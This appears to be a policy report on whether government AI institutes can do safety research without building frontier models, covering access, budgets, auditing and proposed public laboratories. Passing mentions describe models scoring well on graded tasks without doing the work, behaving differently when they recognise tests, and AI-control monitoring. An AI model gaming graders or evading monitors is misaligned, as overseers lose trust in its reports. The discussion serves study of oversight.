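# Can government AI institutes do useful safety research without building frontier models?

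## What the institutes are, and what developers have that they lack

Government AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research how to make them safe. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union's AI Office does some of the same work as a regulator. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A small number of companies (the developers), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. None of the institutes trains its own, so they study the developers' models, mostly on terms the developers have agreed to.

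People disagree about how much this limits the institutes. A body that has never trained a frontier model may miss things that an engineer at a developer would notice, and developers rarely share the data they hold about their models and users. Yet governments already act on the institutes' advice. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a briefing from AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In a passage that appears in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have “significant limitations”. They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would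 be adequate for much more capable systems.

### The institutes

The British institute began with a different purpose. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model learns from a huge body of data and can serve many purposes; frontier models are the most capable foundation models.) According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was meant to secure “sovereign capabilities” and spread the use of safe models through the economy. Ministers modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They never committed the state to training a frontier model, but the phrase “sovereign capabilities” left room for one, and the government had also set aside about £900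 million for public computing.

By November 2023 the body's purpose had narrowed. It had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November, as an international summit at Bletchley Park closed, it became the AI Safety Institute. Its job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to test new models before and after release, so that developers would not be “marking their own homework”. Julian David, head of the trade association techUK, welcomed its three objectives, which were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between the parties, but not to build models.

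In February 2025 the technology secretary changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The minister told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that this did not include deciding what counts as bias. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the launch in 2023, when ministers listed bias and misinformation among the risks to explore. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) worried that AI policy as a whole was now spread across too many departments for anyone to grasp it.

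The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well supplied by the standards of government research. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. According to the last annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. But AISI lacks legal force. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that its early access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026. Consistent with this, Prime Minister Burnham asked the companies in November to be transparent and offered them AISI's evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

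The American body has had a rougher time. It too started as an AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. The department renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, as SSTI, a non-profit that follows US innovation policy, reported, made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials put its record at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. (Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop people misusing a model.)

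CAISI's standing is weaker than that record suggests. In June 2026 it still had no basis in statute, although a House committee had just advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month later its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but too little money, authority and influence. For example, CAISI played only a peripheral part when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

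By November 2026 the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same reporters found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The May 2026 agreements use the older name, CAISI.

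The EU AI Office's main job is to enforce the EU's AI Act on the providers of general-purpose models, whereas AISI has a large technical team but no power to compel developers. The office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, as the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) records. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and wanted at least 160 staff on general-purpose models by 2030.

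An international network links these bodies. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, with the UK as coordinator. The members compare methods and write guidance on evaluating models.

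### How developers make a frontier model, and what they learn on the way

A frontier model starts as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters. In the main training run, which can take months and thousands of specialised chips, software feeds the model text, code and images piece by piece. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a token, roughly a word or part of one), and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

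Before committing that much computing power, developers train a series of smaller models, plot the error against the computing power used, and extend the curve to the size they want. By the end they know how abilities grow with scale, which mixtures of data help, and which runs went wrong and why. The failed runs may be the most instructive, but companies seldom publish them, and an outside tester gets only the model from a successful run.

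During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in the process. If the finished model misleads users in certain situations, the developer's staff can use the checkpoints to find roughly when the behavior appeared and look at what the model was being trained on at the time. A tester who has only the final copy can establish that the behavior exists but has to guess at the cause.

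The main training run produces a model that continues text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills to make it an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks. Staff give the model examples of good answers, then have it attempt many tasks, which people or programs grade. Each round makes highly graded behaviour more likely. The developer knows the tasks and the grading rules, and it can see cases where the model scored well without doing the work. It also knows which failures its staff have trained away. If the model has already practised on situations much like a safety test, passing that test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and an outsider may be unable to find out whether it has practised.

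Refusal training, the safeguard built into the model itself, also happens at this stage. The other safeguards are account monitoring and filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. A developer can keep a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and use it to measure what the model can do. The developer also knows how strict each filter is, what it misses, and how many harmless requests it blocks. An outsider who gets no answer to a dangerous question often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the exchange, or the model lacked the ability to answer.

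The developer then releases the model, though many use it internally first. Once customers have it, the developer collects deployment data, which show how people use the model, how its safeguards perform and what goes wrong. Everyone else learns only of the incidents that reach the press and whatever the company chooses to report.

### Three lacks, and how far access makes up for them

Developers have three things that the institutes lack. The first is training runs, which provide both records and the skill people gain by managing a run. The second is proprietary data, such as the training material, the grading rules and the results of the developer's internal tests. The third is deployment context, which is knowledge of who uses a model, for what, and with what safeguards.

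The remedy depends on which of these is the obstacle. If a government trained its own frontier model, its staff would learn how frontier training works and would have every checkpoint. They would still not know what Anthropic had put into its training data or how OpenAI's customers use its models. An institute can get that kind of information through a contract or a law, but it mostly has to build skill by hiring people who have it or letting its staff learn by doing. The AI Security Institute has hired senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which closes part of the gap, though their knowledge of how developers train models presumably goes out of date quickly.

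For testing a finished model, the terms of access matter as much as the staff. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal values, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they have the model's full internals and can train it further. These categories are rough, and how much a test can find also depends on other factors. For instance, a developer can provide a helpful-only model but still let testers see only its outputs. Even white-box access doesn't include the history of the model's training or information about its users.

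### What counts as useful

The institutes' published totals, 30-odd models for AISI and 40-odd evaluations for CAISI, show that they are busy. That is weak evidence of usefulness, since a tester could run the same routine checks on 40 models and tell nobody anything new. Four tests are more informative:

- The work finds something the developer missed. A flaw that the company's own staff had already logged doesn't count, however serious it is. Outsiders often have to take the company's word on what its staff knew.
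- The work is correct and repeatable. A second team with the same model and method should get the same result. For safety the worst error is usually a false negative, where the testers report that a dangerous ability is absent and the model has it.
- It changes a decision. A developer repairs a safeguard or delays a release, or a government does something it would not otherwise have done.
- Others build on it. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is an example: several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

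Work can be useful without passing all four tests, but correctness is especially important because a wrong result can also change a decision, and other researchers can build on it for years before anyone notices the error. Repeatability is also the hardest of the four for outsiders to check once an institute stops publishing, as the American one has.

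## The case that a state body need not build frontier models

None of these tests requires the tester to have trained a model. Many people think the institutes can do good work without training one, but they disagree about what the institutes need instead. Some think voluntary access to developers' models is enough, while others think the law must require it. A third group wants more of the research that no developer can block, and a fourth would give much of the testing to private auditors. All four positions would be harder to defend if testers with good access kept missing problems that an engineer with training experience would have caught.

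### Access by agreement

To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester needs the model, a network built for the test, and someone who knows how real attackers work. If the model breaks in, the test has shown that it can, regardless of what its developer trained it on.

Governments are unusually well placed to supply knowledge of how attackers work. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which describes its priorities in 2025, lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community among its partners. The institute had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by then, but found that such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so it also had cyber and AI specialists work together to probe each model by hand. To test whether models would help with ordinary crime,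 the institute and other parts of government wrote a large set of requests for technical help with offences, ran them on various models, and had a language model grade how much help each answer gave. Developers can use such results to improve refusal training before release.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. AISI has a team for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated tries or extra training. The team gives extra training to open models, and to some developers' private models through interfaces that ordinary customers don't get. So AISI does train models, though only by adjusting finished ones, and its staff gain some skill from doing so.

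The other part of the argument is about incentives. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that most people at the developers mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. Even companies that want to put safety first can't easily do so, he told TIME in *Geoffrey Irving*. He had also been uneasy that safety work inside a company speeds up AI progress. AISI has no model to sell, and it tests models from rival companies, so its staff can learn about a good defence at one developer and recommend it to another.

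Irving's opinion of government research has risen since he joined AISI. When he left DeepMind in December 2023, he thought he was largely giving up technical safety research, because most of what he wanted to do seemed to need a developer's models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as research that needs white-box access to the best models or full-scale reinforcement learning (the part of post-training in which a model's attempts are scored). But he complains that people at developers come to see this work as all that matters, and that groupthink keeps their safety strategies within a narrow range.

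Irving encouraged people to apply to AISI in both essays, and he was about to start a non-profit that does independent research, so he had reasons to think well of work outside companies. But he is one of few people who have done senior research both inside and outside companies, and his admission that he was wrong is stronger evidence than a recruiter's usual praise.

If access by agreement is enough, the institutes should keep finding serious problems in developers' models that the developers' own staff missed, and developers should keep sharing those models even when it is inconvenient. The record on sharing is already mixed. According to the host's summary of a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving thought voluntary cooperation was working well but some developers were not taking part.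 Six months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from either company. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month.

### Access by law

People who want the institutes to have legal powers see that episode as evidence that those powers are what the institutes lack. A company that can refuse a test can also set the test's terms, including which version of the model the testers get and for how long, and a state training programme would not change that.

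British MPs made this case in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They called AISI's work invaluable, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. I think the last point is the most important, since AISI could be right that a model is dangerous and have no way to stop its release. The MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, and a power to halt deployment. The state's inability to train a frontier model is not one of the ten. The MPs did worry about expertise, but their concern was with the government assembling people with the right skills.

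Parliament has pressed the point for some time. In May 2024 another Commons committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused early access, despite agreeing to it at Bletchley Park, and to publish the developers' reasons (Wired-Gov). In October 2025 an MP asked ministers to assess the effect of making pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model before its public release) compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government had changed its position a year later, when *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had added a clause to a cyber security bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

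It is unclear whether Britain could enforce such a clause. The committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A government can threaten to shut a foreign company out of its market, but that threat is much stronger from the EU than from the UK, and the US government has the most direct power over American developers.

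On this view, the institutes' work should be weakest where developers could choose whether to cooperate, and withheld models, gave access late or kept their training records private. These weaknesses should shrink once a law requires cooperation, even if the state still trains no models. The EU AI Office will be a good test because it already has legal powers. If its staff get the models and documents they ask for and still can't judge whether a model is safe, then a lack of legal power was not the main problem.

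### Research that needs no developer's consent

An institute can also study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Researchers have white-box access to these models from the start, nobody can take it away, and no company can block the work. The models are also fairly close to the frontier in at least one area. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

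Some of AISI's work hardly needs a model. Its alignment researchers, who study how to make an AI system's aims match what people intend, spend part of their time on mathematics. One method they study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that honest arguments will tend to win. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can produce, in polynomial time, a complicated argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute, so the honest side may run out of time and lose. AISI's researchers are looking for versions of debate without this flaw.

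They also want what they call asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if training has converged (roughly, settled on a stable result), some claim about the model must be true, such as that it is honest in a certain domain. Nobody needs a developer's permission to write such a proof, but someone still has to show that a real training run has converged, or come close enough. AISI's theorists are also working on that step, where having no large training runs of their own seems most likely to hurt.

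Studies of people are another good fit for a state body because they mostly need many participants and careful design. In one AISI design, a player acting as a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them, while the other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. An AI system can take either part, so the researchers can measure how well it reads and misleads people. AISI has also published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

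In AI control, researchers try to stop a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad, for instance by having another model monitor it. AISI built a set of test environments called ControlArena, which closely copies the kind of code and infrastructure that leading developers use, and released an early version for anyone to work with. Control research is less independent of the developers than it looks, though. AISI's staff learn about companies' current and planned controls partly by talking to them regularly. The institute has also sketched an argument that an AI agent working inside a company would not leak sensitive information, and the argument depends on three claims:

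- The testers got the model to show its full ability to steal data.
- The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The developer is cautious when it extrapolates from the test results.

An outside body can make progress on the first claim in its own laboratory. The other two depend on the developer's systems and staff.

Shared tools are perhaps the clearest evidence that a state body can do useful safety research without building frontier models. AISI's Inspect splits a test into a dataset of tasks, a solver that determines how the model attempts them, and a scorer that grades the results. A second team can run the same test on another model by changing only the model, which makes results much easier to repeat and compare. AISI also published AgentHarm, a set of tasks for measuring whether AI agents refuse harmful requests. Researchers have downloaded it thousands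 of times, and OpenAI and Anthropic have cited it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to put more weight on work of this kind. They think the institute has been highly effective, but that it can't take early access for granted after the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold models from British testers. They suggest making Inspect the standard framework for public bodies, developers and private testing firms, which would lower the cost of starting such a firm. AISI could also help the government decide what testing to require before it buys AI for critical infrastructure. In research, they favour neglected problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They argue that Britain could be an honest broker here because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They acknowledge that supporting a testing industry goes beyond AISI's current remit, and that taking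 on too much would overstretch its technical staff.

A state body can also help develop standards without building frontier models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI Security Institute staff offered to help industry work out good practice that might later become formal technical standards, and stressed that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements". Developers would therefore have to adopt any resulting standard voluntarily, though the research behind it may not need their consent.

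The main prediction is that results from open-weight models, theory and human studies will hold when tested on closed frontier models. We should also see developers change their practices because of this work, not just cite it. AISI's output should barely fall when it loses access to developers' closed models. If most of its influential findings come from models it can use only with that access, the argument for independence is much weaker.

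### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the work out of government. Private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, would use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts. One reason it gives is that society should avoid "relying entirely on governments" for technical expertise, capacity and agility. A government department hires slowly and pays less than industry, and a model can be out of date within months.

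They want auditors to have access to much more than the finished model, including its internals, how the company trained it, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes safety decisions. They also want auditors to interview staff. Their disagreement with people who think a borrowed model is enough matters because a model can pass every test while the company that built it has poor security or ignores its own safety rules.

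Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current outside assessment, in which assessors look mainly at a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

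An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to go easy on it. The paper proposes several remedies, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of its authors work at organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the idea.

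Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, support independent verification but doubt that it is independent yet. Companies either invite the evaluators or pay them, and in both cases control the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with privileges similar to employees', and disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. So private auditors, like AISI, currently depend on the developers' goodwill. Laws may change this. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual outside audits from 2028.

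Private auditors could do much of the work only if they got deeper access than the institutes do, got it sooner, and could publish damaging findings without companies dropping them. It would also count against relying on them if auditors without security clearance kept missing threats that government specialists recognised.

### Where these positions conflict

The sharpest conflict is between relying on developers' goodwill and compelling them to give access. An institute that needs an invitation to test a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Even honest staff might accept a short deadline, choose milder wording, or give a warning in private that the public should have heard. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because AISI, citing the sensitivity of the work, does not publish the full scope of its methods.

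Legal powers remove that pressure but may make developers less open. An engineer who talks freely to a research partner might mention a strange result that the law does not require the company to disclose. With an inspector, the company has a reason to send its lawyers and disclose only what the law requires. AISI's position is awkward because in October 2026 it was assuring developers that it did not want to mandate requirements, while ministers were asking Parliament for powers to inspect those developers. Having one body do research with developers and another hold the powers might keep some of the benefits of both, but developers would want to know what the first body tells the second.

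Even if private auditors did most of the testing, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commons committee thinks the government must make that decision and answer to Parliament for it, and Kalkar and colleagues likewise don't want private verifiers to decide which risks need regulation. The government would therefore still need its own staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

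Classified knowledge is one of the best reasons to have the state test models, but other researchers can't repeat a test they aren't allowed to see. Shared tools and research on open-weight models are valuable largely because anyone can check them. AISI does both kinds of work with the same limited technical staff, so specialists who are secretly testing an unreleased model are unavailable for work that others could build on.

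## The case that a state body must train large models itself

Some people would have AISI and its counterparts spend part of that limited staff on training large models of their own. Their argument has four parts:

- Some hazards appear only in the most capable models, so research on weaker ones will miss them.
- Researchers can answer some safety questions only by training a model differently and looking at the result.
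- People learn to judge a training run by managing training runs.
- A body that can't build models depends on the companies whose work it judges.

All four are at least partly true. But they mostly support something much smaller than a state-built frontier model.

### Hazards that appear only in the most capable models

The clearest statement of this idea comes from a company that was raising money to train such models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety research needs large models:

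- The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. The examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles.
- The models that matter most are future ones, so researchers need to know how methods and properties change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

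Anthropic had an obvious interest in believing this, but the basic point is hard to dispute. For example, a model too weak to recognise when it is being tested can't behave differently during tests for that reason, so nobody can study that behaviour in weak models.

The four reasons show that researchers must be able to work with large models, but not that they must train them. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, treats the two as the same. It describes a botched training run or a shortage of computing power as a threat to the company's safety work, because that work depends largely on access to frontier technology. This makes sense for a company, since its rivals won't give it access to their best models, but governments have at least sometimes been able to get that access.

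Anthropic also wanted the practical knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly. This is a better reason to build large models, but it applies mainly to organisations that release systems.

### Questions that need a training run

Suppose researchers want to know whether removing certain biology texts from the training data makes a model less able to help someone make a weapon. They need to train one model with the texts and one without, keep everything else the same, and give both the same tests. Even white-box access to a finished model is little help, because extra training may suppress what the model learned from those texts but doesn't produce a model that was never trained on them.

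So better access to finished models can't replace this kind of research, but the institute may not have to do it alone. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) mentions a study that AISI ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the effects of data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data). They ran it on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

The need for matched models is also a reason not to work at frontier scale. Two matched frontier models would cost about twice as much as one, and a careful researcher would want several pairs to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. Even a rich developer would struggle to justify that expense. The same money would pay for many experiments on smaller models, though the value of those experiments would depend on how well the results carry over to frontier models.

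### Skill that comes from doing

If a developer blames a model's strange behaviour on a mistake in the training data, an engineer who has managed a large training run will have an idea of whether that is plausible and which records would settle it. Someone who has only tested finished models may not know what to ask for.

In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, argued that the state "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict", and that most of the people who understood frontier AI worked in private laboratories. They therefore proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would stay close to the cutting edge.

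Sentinel's purpose was to assess and understand frontier AI, and not to push it further without improvements in safety. Companies would first pledge to give it their code and other details of their models, and the law might later require them to. Blair and Hague wanted its staff to design new kinds of model that are easier to interpret and control, so they would train some models. But the proposal was not for a British frontier model, and research on alternative designs doesn't require matching OpenAI.

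Two months earlier, the government's advisers on the AI Council had proposed something similar. The council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) lists seven aims for "national capability", including access to cutting-edge AI for national security and a "proving ground" for testing models before deployment. The council warned that without action the government would face a technology gap that grew harder to close. The proposal does not clearly support building models, however, because the council modelled its proving ground on the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), and one of the lessons it drew was that NACA's laboratory tested aircraft rather than building them.

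By 1931 NACA had the most powerful wind tunnel in the world, and its test pilots worked with engineers to recreate problems that had shown up in service. It also set the first national standards for how aircraft should handle. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a large computer and staff who are free to run experiments on it, including training experiments.

The comparison with NACA makes testing AI look somewhat easier than it is. An engineer can learn how an aircraft works by taking it apart, but a model's parameters reveal little about how its developer produced them. An institute that wants to be an intelligent customer, able to judge what others build, may therefore need more experience of building than NACA did. It can get some of that experience without its own frontier programme. Blair and Hague suggested "tours of duty", in which industry experts spend a year in government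 and officials spend time in companies' laboratories. Working in those laboratories would give officials recent experience of frontier training at almost no cost, though they would need strict rules about whose models they could judge afterwards.

### Dependence on the companies

US export controls in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's overseas staff, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, days after their launch. Hazell calls this the entire case for sovereign AI, since a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else holding the "off switch". Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, which benefits from public spending on computing, but the event itself is good evidence. AISI's loss of early access that autumn showed that someone else can also cut off access for testing.

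If Britain had trained its own frontier model, AISI's researchers could have studied it that week, but they would still have learned little about Fable 5. Chatham House, a London policy institute, raises this objection to an international safety laboratory, arguing that the laboratory would need privileged access to the companies' systems anyway to study frontier models. Building its own model would free a state body from depending on the companies only if that model replaced theirs or resembled them closely enough to stand in for them.

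Training its own large models would give a state body a better, though indirect, idea of what companies can probably do when they refuse to show anyone. If a public team gets a worrying ability out of a certain amount of computing power, it can assume that a developer with fifty times as much has it too. The team would still depend on foreign suppliers, because even Britain's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on American-designed chips.

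### BritGPT and a CERN for AI

In early 2023 some people in British industry and politics wanted a "BritGPT", a large language model trained in Britain with public backing. They mainly worried that Britain would fall behind the American technology companies, so the proposal was closer to industrial policy than to safety research.

The European version is named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where countries share machines that none of them would build alone. Reddel and Pataki (2024), in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, quote the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposing in July 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources in the same way. People also use the name for quite different plans. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one international facility that would do all frontier training, with a second body checking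 that nobody trains frontier models elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who also led the proposal for private auditing, wants countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage compares today's developers to people who each put up a building alone, without the time or expertise to do it well, because they can't or won't work together.

The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes a new European laboratory that would combine in-house teams with outside projects. The laboratory would study how to make AI interpretable and reliable, then scale up the most promising approaches into cutting-edge systems. The paper argues that a newcomer has a chance because DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, got good results at a time when progress had come to depend more on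 post-training.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the opposing case, arguing that a new laboratory that tries to catch up is politically realistic but probably wouldn't do much for safety. A pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would do more, but is very unlikely. The essay instead proposes a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe, whatever the law requires, has more reason to want the laboratory.

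In practice, governments have funded others to build large models. The European Union launched a competition in February 2026 to fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The winning consortium, EUROPA, will train an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission. In Germany, *Next Frontier AI* describes a €125 million competition run by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, to create three private frontier laboratories. Britain is giving time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer to Cosine, a start-up developing a coding model (City AM, *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*). Banks and defence companies will help shape the model's security requirements and commercial uses. None of these schemes puts the model-builders inside a safety institute.

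### What it would cost

The institutes have far too little money to train a frontier model. DSIT (2025) budgeted £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute (AISI) from 2026–27 to 2029–30, down from £66 million, "to maintain current operations". Part of that money goes to outside researchers, and AISI says its grant funding is more than £15 million.

CAISI has much less. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the committee members who set the budget, says that Congress allocated CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. In *NIST Budget Update* (2026), NIST officials Gates and Szakal list $11 million, and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. The increase would pay for testing and joint research with industry, though the administration wants to cut NIST's total laboratory budget from $844 million to $729 million.

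| Body or proposal | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $11 million | Testing, research and standards |
| AISI, 2026–27 | £60 million | Testing and research |
| SPRIND's competition | €125 million | Starting three private laboratories |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500 million | Backing British AI companies |
| DeepMind, before its 2023 merger | about £1 billion a year | Running a leading developer |
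| European "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | Building trustworthy general-purpose AI |

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so any estimate is rough. Blair and Hague put the cost of runs in 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars, with computing power doubling every six months. If that rate held for three years, a frontier run in 2026 would use 2⁶ = 64 times as much computing power. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8, so the run would cost roughly 23 times as much. Starting from a cautious $100 million, the 2026 run would cost $2.3 billion, which is nearly 30 years of AISI's budget and about 200 years of CAISI's. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, and it excludes staff, failed runs and earlier experiments.

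Public computers don't close the gap. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, the whole machine would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and it fits Blair and Hague's forecast of what the British state would have by 2026. A run 64 times larger would occupy the whole machine for about 16 years, and nobody else could use it during that time. DSIT committed £1 billion to expanding the public AI research computers twenty-fold, and Hazell reports that a £750 million machine is due in 2030, but by then the frontier will have moved again.

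Pay is also a problem. AISI's £60 million, divided among 100 technical staff, would be £600,000 each, which has to cover computing, grants and other employees' wages as well as their own. The most sought-after researchers at the leading developers can earn more than that in pay alone. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to have special freedom to recruit and a leader from a frontier company. Building models might attract people who find testing dull, but it would also train them for much better-paid jobs.

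Blair and Hague took DeepMind's billion a year as their standard and thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to be globally relevant. AISI has about 6 per cent of that sum, yet its tools are widely used and companies have cited its work. This standard looks too strict for institutes that test models, but it seems about right, or even too low by now, for a laboratory that builds frontier models.

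### Racing, and judging one's own model

If a government found the money, it would become one more competitor, and other governments might respond by spending more. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, then began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers. It may have been right to release its models, but its history shows how hard it is to keep building frontier models only to study them.

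A state laboratory might find restraint easier because it would have no shareholders, but ministers who have spent billions will want visible results. Petropoulos and colleagues also expect part of their laboratory's income to come from licensing technology and renting out computing power, which would bring back some of the commercial pressure that makes people want a public laboratory.

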